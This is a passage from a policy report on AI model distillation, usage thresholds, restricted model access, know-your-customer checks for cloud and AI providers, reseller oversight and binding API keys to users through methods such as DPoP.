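In November, Reuters reported a similar disagreement among people closer to the work. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The article, which AsiaOne carried as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. These establish that distillation is common, but how much it helps is harder to show.

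The best argument that distillation helps a lot comes from the companies' behaviour. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that well-funded firms in a highly competitive market would not keep running such elaborate operations if they gained nothing. It adds that China's industry for producing expert training data is less developed, so Chinese developers may depend more on American models for that data. This is partly persuasive, but firms also pay for things that help only a little, especially when they are cheap.

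CNAS relies too heavily on the volume of data. It claims that the tokens taken from Claude, even divided among the three companies, would exceed R1's 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples "by orders of magnitude". Dividing Lambert's total equally gives each company 8 to 21 times R1's figure. But MiniMax had about four-fifths of the exchanges. At Lambert's rates, DeepSeek got 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, which is less than R1's 6.4 billion.

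Lambert, who builds models himself, thinks distillation's effect is shrinking. It is most useful in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate good worked answers, particularly when a developer enters a field where it has little experience. A great deal of reinforcement learning follows, in which the model has to learn from its own attempts, and another model's outputs can't replace those attempts. Lambert also warns that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that badly matched examples can make the student worse. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, agrees that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the real jumps in ability come from reinforcement learning. His company, Zyphra, distils as well.

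Epoch AI takes a position between the two sides. It guesses that distillation can cut the computing a developer needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold, which is roughly the gap between Chinese companies and the American leaders. Epoch AI admits that the evidence for this is thin, because the savings varied enormously between benchmarks.

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI. One would expect a steady lag if Chinese companies have to wait for a model before they can copy it, but also if they have fewer chips. CNAS describes how to separate the two explanations by training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. Nobody outside the companies has what this experiment requires, and running it at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

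Distillation probably helps substantially, but no measurement supports calling it "the main reason". For setting a threshold, Lambert's point about new fields matters more than the overall figure. If the first few thousand good examples in a new field are the most valuable, a volume limit will take effect only after the customer has them.

### Five ways to draw the line

An API provider could set its threshold in tokens, in requests from a group of linked accounts, or in money spent. It could instead base the threshold on the type of output the customer wants or on what the model can do, regardless of volume.

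| Threshold | Harm it tracks best | Legitimate users it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per month | Copying in bulk through a few accounts | Software companies running agents; researchers making training data |
| Requests per linked group | Copying spread over many accounts | Universities; popular apps; services that pass on many customers' requests |
| Spending | Large-scale use at list price | Nearly every big customer |
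| Type of output | Copying of reasoning or judgement | Teachers; people who test models; companies that grade their own chatbots |
| Capability of the model | Serious misuse that needs few requests | Security teams and scientists with good reasons to ask |

**Tokens** are easy to count because the provider bills for them. But 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1, and that is not an unusual amount. A software company with thirty agents, each writing 50 tokens a second around the clock, would use about that many in a month. Lambert mentions a 20-billion-token set of worked examples for Olmo 3, an open research model, and thinks a set ten times larger would be reasonable.

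At the other extreme, Reuters describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for improving an Alibaba model. A token limit low enough to catch this project would be too low for a business to accept. A limit per account would not have caught the campaigns against Claude either. At Lambert's rates, the 24,000 accounts averaged 7 to 17 million tokens each, which one busy agent can generate in two to four days.

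A provider that does use tokens should count the prompts as well as the answers. A developer that uses Claude to grade another model's work, or to remove errors from a dataset, may send very long prompts and get back a single number.

**Requests per linked group** would have been the most useful measure in February, provided that Anthropic could tell which accounts belonged together. The threshold is hard to choose because a shop's customer-service assistant could easily get thousands of questions a week about returns. SecureWorld quotes the agencies' view that thousands to millions of queries on a single topic are "far exceeding legitimate use", which might be true of millions but not always of thousands. The shop's assistant would also send the same instructions with each question, so repetition alone doesn't show that use is illegitimate.

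A single provider also does not see the whole group's use. A customer can reach the same OpenAI model through OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, and CNAS notes that each company sees only its own part. Amazon promises its customers that it will not share their prompts and outputs with the companies that made the models. The accounts may also belong to a reseller with unrelated customers, in which case the total of their requests does not measure any one customer's use.

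**Spending** is a poor basis for an API threshold, and a worse one for subscriptions. The agencies describe companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among pools of accounts. Subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they use the model, so the agencies suggest comparing usage with the price of the subscription. Even where customers pay by the token, harmful use can cost little. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the price of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, as $125 per million output tokens. At that rate, a hacker who needed 200,000 tokens to break into one hospital would pay $25, while four billion tokens would cost $500,000, which is an ordinary bill for a large company.

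**The type of output** is a closer guide to what a distiller wants. To make distillation harder, many American developers hide their models' full reasoning and sell only the answer or a summary. Lambert thinks the fine-tuning data would be very hard to use without the reasoning, so it helps for a provider to look more closely at customers who repeatedly try to extract it. A single request proves very little, since a maths teacher also wants every step. Requests to grade answers are even harder to judge, because companies routinely use one model to check another's work. Much of what MiniMax sought was working computer code, which Anthropic's honest customers also buy.

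A provider's response to a customer who crosses the threshold should depend on how often the provider will be wrong. The agencies recommend giving suspected distillers subtly worse answers without telling them, while informing legitimate safety researchers of any change. Telling a distiller would help it switch accounts, but The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that an innocent customer would get worse answers and have no way to find out. A threshold based on volume would flag many such customers. It makes more sense to use volume and output type together to decide whom to question, and to reserve secret countermeasures for cases with evidence as specific as the metadata in February.

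### Limits based on what the model can do

A company that sells access to a finished model can test the model's capabilities before deciding who may use it, whereas such tests come too late for a company that rents out chips. Basing access on capability tests is the only one of the five approaches that helps much against someone who needs just a few dangerous answers.

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a selected group of technology and cybersecurity companies instead of releasing it publicly, because it feared that such a model could make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic believed that AI models had become better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to ITPro, the launch partners in the scheme, called Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft,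 Cisco, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, and were to use the model for defensive security work.

The scheme began with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. They seem to have qualified because of the importance of the systems they look after. Anthropic estimates in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people.

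That is a good reason to help an organisation defend itself, and it is easy to verify for a company like Apple. It gives less information about the individual employees who will use the model, or about how well the partner guards its API keys. It also favours large organisations. A hospital's security contractor, or two volunteers who maintain a program that thousands of companies depend on, may need the model just as much and have no obvious way to get an invitation.

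Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announces an expanded Cyber Verification Program, to which "qualifying security professionals" have been able to apply since October 2026. The program has three tiers, and existing Glasswing partners move to the Specialized Access tier. Every tier includes Anthropic's most capable models, and the classifiers that normally block risky requests interfere less with members' work. The tiers presumably differ mainly in how much remains blocked, so the threshold now applies to a kind of request as well as to a model. This is an improvement for a security team that only wants help testing its own network.

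Once people can apply for access, the evidence they provide matters much more. In February, Anthropic listed security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up schemes among the routes that people most often exploited to create fraudulent accounts, and it tightened verification for all three. Applicants can easily fake a job title or a company website, but it would be harder to fake an employer's confirmation, a record of reporting flaws to the companies affected, or a client's written permission to test its systems. A genuine security professional can usually produce each of these.

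Restricting a model also keeps it from distillers who don't have a partner's credentials. Epoch AI lists this as one reason distillation may not be enough for companies with less compute to keep up. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects the effect to be temporary and to hurt independent Chinese developers more than big technology companies with plenty of their own data. If Lambert is right that weaker models often make better teachers, a developer would have to restrict much more than its best model to stop distillation. He doubts that any leading company will give up selling API access to do that.

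The milder option is to attach conditions to a model's use instead of choosing customers one by one. Anthropic did this when it required businesses using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days' retention of their data. Retention lets the provider look back for patterns that aren't visible in any single request. Honest customers lose some privacy, but a small company can meet the condition as easily as a large one.

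These restrictions will be much less useful once other companies sell similar abilities without them. Anthropic expects cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities soon, and presents Glasswing partly as a way to prepare institutions for them. A provider that restricts a model should decide at the start what would make it relax the restriction, such as a rival's unrestricted model matching the restricted model's scores on the same tests. Otherwise it may keep turning away honest defenders long after attackers have found another supplier.

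## Checking the customer and the customer's customers

A threshold works only if the provider knows whose use to count. Banks call identifying their customers "know your customer", or KYC, and cloud and AI companies have adopted the name and most of the method.

The most detailed official plan for know-your-customer (KYC) checks in cloud computing is still the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. The Commerce Department never finalized it, but the text is specific enough to serve as a model, and even covers customers who have no street address. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces most of it as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

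The proposed identity checks covered every foreign customer of an American IaaS provider, including people on free trials, however little compute they rented. Providers would have to check a French student renting one processor for an afternoon as well as a lab renting 20,000 chips, though they could adjust the depth of the checks to the risk. The proposal's definition of IaaS requires that customers can run software "that is not predefined". This probably excludes model APIs, because their customers send requests to software that the provider has chosen.

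### From application to decision

Suppose Larkfield, an invented company registered in Delaware, asks an American cloud provider for 1,000 H100s at a site in Norway.

The provider starts by collecting details about the customer. For a foreign company, the 2024 proposal lists its name, main place of business, country of registration, owners, means of payment, email address and phone number, and the places from which it will use the service. The provider also logs the internet address, date and time of each visit. This establishes only what the applicant says about itself, but the details are useful later because two customers who share a bank card or a phone number may be the same customer. Internet addresses are weaker evidence because they show only the last machine the connection passed through.

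Next, the provider checks the details against something the applicant doesn't control. The proposal called for this check before the account opened, using documents, such as a passport or a certificate of incorporation, or other methods, such as looking the company up in a public registry. A registry entry shows that Larkfield exists, but not that the applicant works there, and anyone can copy a real company's details. The provider can reduce this risk by contacting the company through a phone number or address it found independently.

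The third step is to trace who owns and controls the customer. Delaware's public register does not list owners, so the provider has to ask Larkfield and then look for evidence. In the proposal, a beneficial owner is an individual who exercises "substantial control" over the customer, or who owns or controls at least 25% of it. The words "or controls" matter when an individual holds a stake through another company. If a woman owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of the customer, she indirectly owns only 24% of the customer. But she controls the holding company, and through it the whole 40%, so she should count. This step fails when somebody holds shares on another person's behalf, or when five cousins hold 20% each.

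The provider then screens every name it has found against government lists. The main American ones are the Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive US goods, and the Treasury's list of people and companies that Americans generally may not do business with. Export and sanctions laws require this screening, and the proposal's identification rules don't mention it. Finding no match shows only that the name, as spelled, is not on the lists. Chinese and Arabic names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, and a listed company can set up a subsidiary under a new name.

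BIS tried to deal with such subsidiaries in 2025 through its Affiliates Rule, which covers unlisted companies that are at least 50% owned by listed parties. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains that the rule adds listed owners' stakes together, so it covers a customer if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 25%. The customer is then subject to the strictest of its owners' restrictions, whether or not the exporter knew who owned it.

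This is difficult to follow. As of August 2026, no commercial screening tool could add up ownership across the lists, according to Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026). European privacy law and China's law against foreign sanctions may also bar a company from obtaining some of the ownership data.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) notice *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended the Affiliates Rule until November 9, 2026, unless BIS extends the suspension, so anyone screening customers should check the rule's current status first. During the suspension, the restrictions generally apply only to listed parties, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, but exporters should still look for signs that a subsidiary will pass goods to its listed parent.

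The fifth step is to record what the customer wants the chips for. The proposal's identification rules would require providers to ask where customers will use the service, but not why. The provider also needs to know, for example, whether Larkfield will train a model or run one, and who will receive the results. It usually can't verify the answers, but it can later compare them with the power and network data.

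The proposal required written procedures for refusing an account, for limiting or monitoring one while checks continue, for closing one after checks fail, and for helping customers whom the provider has wrongly failed to identify. For example, Larkfield might be limited to fifty chips while the provider waits for its ownership records. A temporary account could become permanent because nobody wants to lose the sale. To discourage this, the proposal required each provider to tell the Commerce Department every year how many foreign accounts it had not verified, when it had opened them, and when it would close them if the checks still failed. Ideally, the person who decides whether to grant access would not earn a commission on the sale.

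Finally, the provider checks again when something changes. The proposal required customers to report new beneficial owners. It required providers to re-verify customers' information periodically and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it. But a customer's status under export controls can change without a new owner, for instance if its Singaporean parent company moves its headquarters to Beijing. The provider should therefore also check again when a new company starts paying the bill or the customer asks for ten times as many chips.

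Banks face the same question about how often to check. In November 2026, FinCEN, the Treasury's anti-money-laundering office, proposed changing how often banks collect ownership information for business accounts (WilmerHale, *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection*, 2026).

### A way out of the identity checks

Providers could avoid most of this procedure if the Commerce Secretary approved their program for deterring abuse. A program had to keep an up-to-date list of warning signs of malicious cyber activity, look for those signs, and respond to them. A senior manager or the board had to approve the program. The Secretary would also consider whether the provider helped law enforcement and took part in a group that shared data on abuse. The Secretary could withdraw the exemption at any time, and it did not cover the separate duty to report large training runs.

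This is a reasonable trade for preventing misuse, because a hacker with a genuine passport passes an identity check but might be caught by monitoring his behaviour. But monitoring behaviour does not show where a customer's parent company is headquartered, so a provider with such an exemption would still have to trace ownership to comply with the 2026 export rule.

### One company under different ownership tests

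The 25% test identifies people, whereas BIS's export rules depend on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The two tests can produce opposite results for the same customer.

Suppose a holding company in Singapore owns all of Larkfield, and a company listed on the Beijing stock exchange owns all of the holding company. The listed company's largest shareholder has 12%. Larkfield's manager lives in California.

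Under the 2024 proposal, Larkfield is a US person because it is organised under American law. No individual owns 25% of it. The manager exercises substantial control but is also a US person, because the definition includes anyone located in the United States. If the provider stops there, the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, and none of the proposal's other identification rules apply to the account. A more suspicious provider might decide that the chairman in Beijing also exercises substantial control, but the proposal's definitions do not explain what "substantial control" means.

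Larkfield is a covered customer under the headquarters test because its ultimate parent is based in Beijing. Larkfield's 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP, and a licence is required.

Anthropic uses a third test for its own services. It bars companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms with headquarters in regions where it does not sell, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. Changing Larkfield's owners changes the results:

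| Who owns Larkfield | 2024 proposal | BIS headquarters test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing company, 100%, through Singapore | Probably exempt | Covered | Barred |
| Beijing company, 40%; American founder, 60% | Probably exempt | Probably not covered | Allowed |
| Investor living in Shanghai, 30%; American founder, 70% | Must identify the investor | Not covered | Allowed |

The tests differ because the 2024 proposal was meant to help investigators identify a person after a cyberattack, while the headquarters test is meant to keep computing power from companies under a particular government's authority. A provider subject to both kinds of rule should record the whole chain of ownership, with percentages and dates, and apply each test to that record. Applying both takes little more work than applying one, since most of the effort goes into tracing ownership.

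### Identity assurance levels

The provider has to decide how sure it needs to be of the identity of the person who signs on Larkfield's behalf. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines three identity assurance levels in the fourth revision of its *Digital Identity Guidelines*, published in 2025. Federal agencies use these levels, and private companies often refer to them.

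| Level | What the checker does | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | Confirms basic details with a credible source and takes some steps to link them to the applicant | Invented people and crude mass fraud |
| IAL2 | Demands stronger evidence and checks it more rigorously, often by remote means such as comparing a face with a passport photo | Ordinary forgery and stolen documents |
| IAL3 | Has a trained agent deal with the applicant at a physical site, and records a biometric such as a fingerprint or facial image | Skilled and determined impostors |

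A contract that refers to a level should also name the edition, because under the previous edition, from 2017, IAL1 did not require any link to a real person.

These levels measure confidence in who a person is, not whether she may act for Larkfield, who owns Larkfield, or what she will do with the API key. An honest director of a Chinese company's Irish subsidiary could pass IAL3 without telling the provider anything about the parent. So for most large customers, going from IAL2 to IAL3 would probably add less than examining their ownership more closely. The higher level makes more sense for an individual who wants access to a model with dangerous capabilities, because then the person is what matters.

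### KYC as a condition of selling chips

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) checks part of an export licence. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews American exporters' applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to customers in China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

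The exporter must send BIS a description of how the buyer will keep military users and parties on restricted lists from using the chips remotely. It must also list the intended remote renters that are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or have an ultimate parent there. If the buyer is a cloud company, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to undisclosed users or without BIS's permission, and will not give a prohibited party remote access to any algorithm trained on them. The last requirement is an unusual extension of KYC from the chips to what is trained on them.

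The list of users is a good idea, but it suits cloud companies poorly. For a cloud company in Shanghai, it would include nearly every customer. The company would also have to write the list before the chips arrived, when it might not yet have signed most of those customers. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list. A buyer with one known tenant could comply far more easily.

The information also reaches BIS through an exporter that wants to make the sale. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what exporters certify, but its paperwork estimate suggests it didn't expect much detail. It predicted 100 more applications a year and 28.3 extra hours of work in total, or about 17 minutes per application.

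### What AI companies and clouds check

AI companies have introduced some of these checks for their API customers, though no general law requires them to. In April 2025, OpenAI began checking one person's government ID for each organisation. Each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI's API verification for orgs a first step, say analysts* (2025). Avivah Litan, an analyst at Gartner, called the check a "baby step" and warned that it could give a false sense of security.

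The current version is stricter. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes a business check and an identity check. Some products require the first, some the second, and some both. The business check may cover the organisation's legal name, address, registration or tax number, official documents and intended use. OpenAI may compare these with public records, screen the organisation for risk, and ask for proof that the applicant is authorised to act for it. The identity check requires a physical government ID and sometimes a selfie. One person can now verify only one account or organisation.

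Before that last change, one ID could verify about four organisations a year, so someone opening accounts in bulk through 24,000 verified organisations would have needed around 6,000 people's IDs. Now they would need 24,000. People do sell the use of their IDs, but that many would be much harder to recruit.

However, the check applies only to certain features. A customer who fails can keep using whatever they already had access to, so the check does little to prevent misuse of the ordinary models.

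Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar procedure, which the company is introducing for "a few use cases". An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and its representative shows a physical ID and may have to take a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. The page does not list ownership among the details Anthropic collects, so to apply its 50% rule, Anthropic presumably has to look up the owners itself or rely on customers to obey its terms.

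Requiring an ID and a live selfie resembles an IAL2 check, though neither company claims on its page to meet a NIST level. Both companies refuse mobile driving licences and other digital IDs. This is a little odd, because the issuer can sign a digital ID cryptographically, which makes it harder to forge than a plastic card shown to a camera. NIST's current guidelines allow digital IDs signed this way.

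The large cloud providers mostly began their customer checks with the billing account. In 2025, Google let people create a key for its Gemini models with an ordinary Google account and required a billing account for paid use. Amazon's Bedrock, which sells access to several companies' models, had first-time users of Anthropic's models fill in a form about their company and intended use. A form like this records the intended use but does not verify it. Microsoft required registration for some OpenAI models and for permission to loosen the content filters.

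All of these companies check an account, an organisation or one representative, but their procedures don't identify each person who sends a request. A company with 5,000 employees or a million app users can pass these checks with one manager's passport.

OpenAI's optional safety identifier is the closest thing to a check on individual users. Customers using OpenAI's cybersecurity models have good reason to supply one for each user, because OpenAI may otherwise temporarily cut off their whole organisation if it detects suspicious activity above a certain level. If the customer has supplied identifiers, OpenAI may instead suspend only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

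### Checking a reseller's customers

A provider that sells through a reseller checks the reseller, but the reseller's customers use the service. Under the 2024 proposal, an American reseller counted as a provider and had the same duties, although it could adopt the checking program of the company whose capacity it resold. The Commerce Department had no direct authority over foreign resellers, so the proposal made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers.

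The provider had to ensure that each foreign reseller had a written identification program, give the Commerce Department a copy within ten days of a request, and certify the program every year. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was neglecting its checks, it had to take steps to close the account. Once the provider knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it had thirty days to end the relationship.

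Most of this is a contractual promise backed by the threat of losing access. The alternatives give the provider more information but are harder to arrange.

| Method | What it gives the provider | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual promise | A ground for cutting off the reseller | The reseller reports on itself |
| Passing user identities upstream | A way to follow or block one user | A dishonest reseller can invent users |
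| Audit | Evidence that the records exist and match real people | Covers only a sample, at one time |
| Licensing | A public authority's judgment of the reseller | Needs a law and a regulator |

**Promises** take little effort and suit a reseller with a reputation to protect. They work poorly when the reseller depends on income from customers the provider would refuse. A reseller can also easily copy its written program from someone else. The provider's thirty-day period begins only when it knows that the reseller has not fixed the problem, so the provider has little reason to investigate.

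**Passing identities upstream** is already technically simple. Vercel runs a gateway that forwards developers' requests to several model companies, and its *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how a developer can attach a safety identifier to each request for providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

A dishonest reseller could give one heavy user a thousand identifiers, making that person look like a thousand occasional users. Even if resellers are honest, their identifiers for the same user may not match, because each reseller may scramble a different username. It would be better for resellers to pass the provider pseudonyms for all users and verified names only for those above a set volume. Resellers would still worry that the provider might approach their best customers directly, so the contract would need to forbid that.

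**Audits** can test whether there is a real person or company behind each identifier. The provider picks some at random and asks for the records. If the reseller has failed to check 10% of its users, a random sample of 50 has only about a 0.5% chance of missing them all:

0.90^50 ≈ 0.005

If the reseller has failed to check 2% of its customers, the chance that the sample misses all of them rises to about 36%. Those 2% may also account for most of the traffic, so the provider should sample by tokens or chip-hours instead of by user. A customer responsible for a third of the use is then almost certain to be sampled. The auditor should also contact some of the customers, since a reseller that invents users can also fake their paperwork.

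**Licensing** would let a regulator inspect resellers and publish a list of approved ones, so that providers wouldn't each have to investigate the same firms. Resellers would also risk losing their licence if they broke the rules. But licensing only works where resellers depend on the country that issues the licence, and it could easily drive out small, honest firms while illegal ones carried on. It seems worth considering for resellers of large blocks of chips, because there are few of them and they have physical sites. There are probably far too many resellers of API access to license.

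For now, the most practical approach is for the provider to require user identifiers by contract and sample the heaviest users unannounced. It can start with resellers whose traffic does not match what they say about their customers.

### The market in resold and stolen access

Some participants in this market are ordinary companies trying to get around regional restrictions. Anthropic acknowledged in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that companies from countries such as China were still using its services, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Such companies would pass a check of the billing country. This was the background to Anthropic's 50% ownership rule.

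Others resell access as a business, like the proxy network that Anthropic described in February 2026. Their customers may not all be distillers or criminals. Someone in a country where a model is not sold may want help with homework or a computer program, and may not know where the access comes from.

A third group sells stolen access. In May 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud credentials to reach AI models, apparently to sell the access while the account's owner paid. Sysdig estimated that an unnoticed attack could, in the worst case, cost a victim more than $46,000 a day, based on the accounts' limits.

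Microsoft took a similar group to court. In early 2025, it accused a network it called Storm-2139 of collecting publicly exposed customer credentials, using them to reach its AI services, and reselling the access with instructions for producing harmful images. Microsoft sorted the participants into those who made the tools, those who supplied them, and those who used them. It named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

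These cases exposed different weaknesses. The subsidiaries got past checks that covered a company's location but not its parent. The proxy network relied on accounts that were easy to open in bulk. The thieves did not have to pass an identity check because their victims had already passed it. Stricter KYC would make the first two routes harder but would not stop the third, and it might make stolen credentials more valuable.

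Nobody has a good estimate of the whole market. The published figures come from providers and security companies that investigated particular groups, which may be larger or more careless than most. The number of fraudulent accounts is also a poor measure of use, since one account may serve hundreds of people and another may sit idle as a spare.

### How far the comparison with banks goes

Banks have dealt with other firms' customers for much longer. A small bank in Latvia that wants to make payments in dollars may hold an account at a large bank in New York, an arrangement called correspondent banking. The New York bank investigates the Latvian bank, its owners and its controls. International standards do not normally require it to investigate each of the Latvian bank's customers.

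The standards are stricter for payable-through accounts, in which the small bank's customers can use the New York account directly. The New York bank must make sure that the small bank has checked those customers and can provide the information on request. These accounts are the closer match for a reseller of API access, because its customers' requests go straight to the provider's model. The standards also suggest a compromise on privacy, in which the reseller keeps the names and the provider can obtain them when it has a reason.

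But the banking system has safeguards that resellers of AI access lack. Both banks hold licences, and supervisors inspect them. Payment messages normally carry the names of the sender and the recipient, while an API request carries a key and, at best, a pseudonym. A bank that becomes suspicious can sometimes freeze the money, whereas an AI provider can close the account but cannot take back the answers it has already given.

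Even with those supports, banks get deceived. Denmark's Danske Bank pleaded guilty in December 2022 to defrauding American banks by misleading them about its Estonian branch's customers and controls. About $160 billion had passed through the American banks for the branch's foreign customers. Danske was a large, licensed bank in a well-governed country, and the American banks had asked it questions. A cloud provider that relies on a questionnaire from a little-known reseller is in a weaker position than those banks were.

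American regulators are also moving towards letting banks concentrate on their riskiest customers. The FDIC (2026), which insures bank deposits and supervises many banks, welcomed FinCEN's November proposal because it would give banks more flexibility to focus on the greatest threats. AI providers could reasonably do the same. They could accept promises from resellers that sell small volumes of access to ordinary models, and require checkable records from those that sell frontier-scale capacity or access to the most dangerous models.

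## Linking an API key to the person or machine using it

Larkfield, the invented Delaware company, could pass every check on its owners without knowing who is sending requests with its API key. An ordinary key works for anyone who has a copy, and criminals search for them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking hacker who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for credentials that developers had left in the code. In related break-ins, attackers took a company's AI keys from its software suppliers and used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

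The table lists several ways providers can tie a credential to its rightful user, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to fake. The methods at the bottom identify machines much better than they identify people.

| Method | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open | Burden on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and location limits | The request came through an approved address | Who is behind the address | Low, until the addresses change |
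| Short-lived tokens | Somebody obtained this credential recently | Who holds a copy now | Low, with a good software library |
| Proof of possession | The sender can use a particular private key | Where the request started | Moderate: storing keys and signing requests |
| Workload identity | A particular program in a particular cloud account sent the request | Who gave the program its input | Low in one cloud, higher across several |
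| Hardware security key | Somebody with the device approved a sign-in | Whether it was the owner, and what happened next | Buying and replacing devices |
| Device attestation | The request comes from a genuine device, perhaps running approved software | Who is using the device | High: many kinds of device, some too old |
| Attestation from a trusted execution environment | A known program is running in protected memory | Who is using the program | Highest: special hardware and a list of approved software versions |

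### Approved addresses and short-lived tokens

To limit a key by network, Larkfield gives the provider a list of its servers' internet addresses, and the provider refuses requests from anywhere else. This takes a few minutes to set up and would stop most people who find a key in an app. It doesn't stop a thief who has broken into one of the servers, and if Larkfield changes cloud companies and forgets to update the list, the provider will refuse Larkfield's own requests.

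Location restrictions are weaker, because the provider only checks which country an IP address belongs to. Operators linked to Alibaba got around them with residential proxies, which pass traffic through ordinary household connections. Most of the 5,380 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to one Moonshot campaign appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

Short-lived tokens limit how long a stolen copy is useful. Larkfield's server identifies itself to the provider and receives a token that works for, say, an hour, and the software fetches a new one before the old one expires. The attackers who used a stolen key for three weeks had about 500 hours of access, and a one-hour token would have given them about 0.2% of that. But the server needs a credential to request tokens, and if that is a permanent password in the same file, the thief can take it and request tokens too.

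### One signed request, from enrolment to the check

Proof of possession removes the need to send a reusable secret. It uses a pair of cryptographic keys, a private key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them. The owner can give the public key to anyone.

With mutual TLS, the customer's machine presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key when it opens an encrypted connection. TLS is the encryption behind ordinary secure websites, where normally only the website proves its identity. The method is well tested, but many companies route their traffic through equipment that ends one encrypted connection and starts another. The provider then sees the equipment's certificate, or none, unless somebody configures the equipment to pass on the details of the machine's certificate. Larkfield also has to renew its certificates before they expire.

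DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, puts a signature in each request instead, so it survives the journey through such equipment. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out the standard. A model provider could use it like this:

1. **Enrolment.** Larkfield's server creates a key pair in a security chip that will not release the private key. An administrator registers the public key with the provider.
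2. **Getting a token.** The server sends the provider a signed request for a token. The provider checks the signature and returns a token that lasts ten minutes and contains a fingerprint of the public key. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and in practice no two pieces of data share one.
3. **Signing.** To send a prompt, the server writes a short proof containing the web address it is calling, the type of request, the time, a random ID and a fingerprint of the token. The chip signs the proof, and the server sends it with the prompt and the token.
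4. **Checking.** The provider checks the signature against the public key in the proof, and checks that this key's fingerprint matches the one in the token. It confirms that the address, request type and token match, that the time is recent, and that it has not seen the random ID before. Only then does it check the account's allowance, as it would for an ordinary API key.

A thief who copies the token can't make a valid new proof. If she signs one with her own private key, the fingerprints won't match. If she copies one of Larkfield's old proofs, the provider will reject it because it has seen the random ID before or because the time is too old. Fett and colleagues list detecting such replays as one of the standard's purposes.

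WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) says this makes token theft "a non-event". That is fair for a token that leaks through a log file, one of WorkOS's examples, but a thief who controls Larkfield's server can get the chip to sign requests for as long as she keeps that control. The provider can at least stop her from preparing proofs for later use by requiring each one to include a random number it has just issued.

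The DPoP signature also does not cover the prompt, so it can't be used to settle a later dispute between Larkfield and the provider about what Larkfield asked. For that, they would need a different kind of signature that covers the whole message.

Now suppose a Larkfield employee sets up a website where strangers can type prompts, and the company's server forwards them. Every check succeeds, because the key, the token and the server are all genuine. The provider knows that the request passed through Larkfield's server but not where it started. A better key cannot fix this, because the key's holder is willingly sharing access.

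Proof of possession would still hinder the proxy services that resell access to Claude. Anthropic reports that these services rely partly on stolen API keys. Those keys would stop working, so the services would need accounts of their own or accomplices with accounts. An accomplice could no longer plausibly blame the traffic on a leaked key.

### Tying requests to programs, people and devices

Workload identity means identifying the program that sends a request. The cloud platform where Larkfield's program runs already has a record of which account started it and on which machine. The platform gives the program a short-lived signed statement of those facts, which the program exchanges for a token from the model provider, so Larkfield no longer has to store a permanent secret. Amazon and Google already let programs on their clouds access their other services in much the same way. A program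 on a developer's laptop has no such platform to issue this statement, so many companies would need a separate method for their staff.

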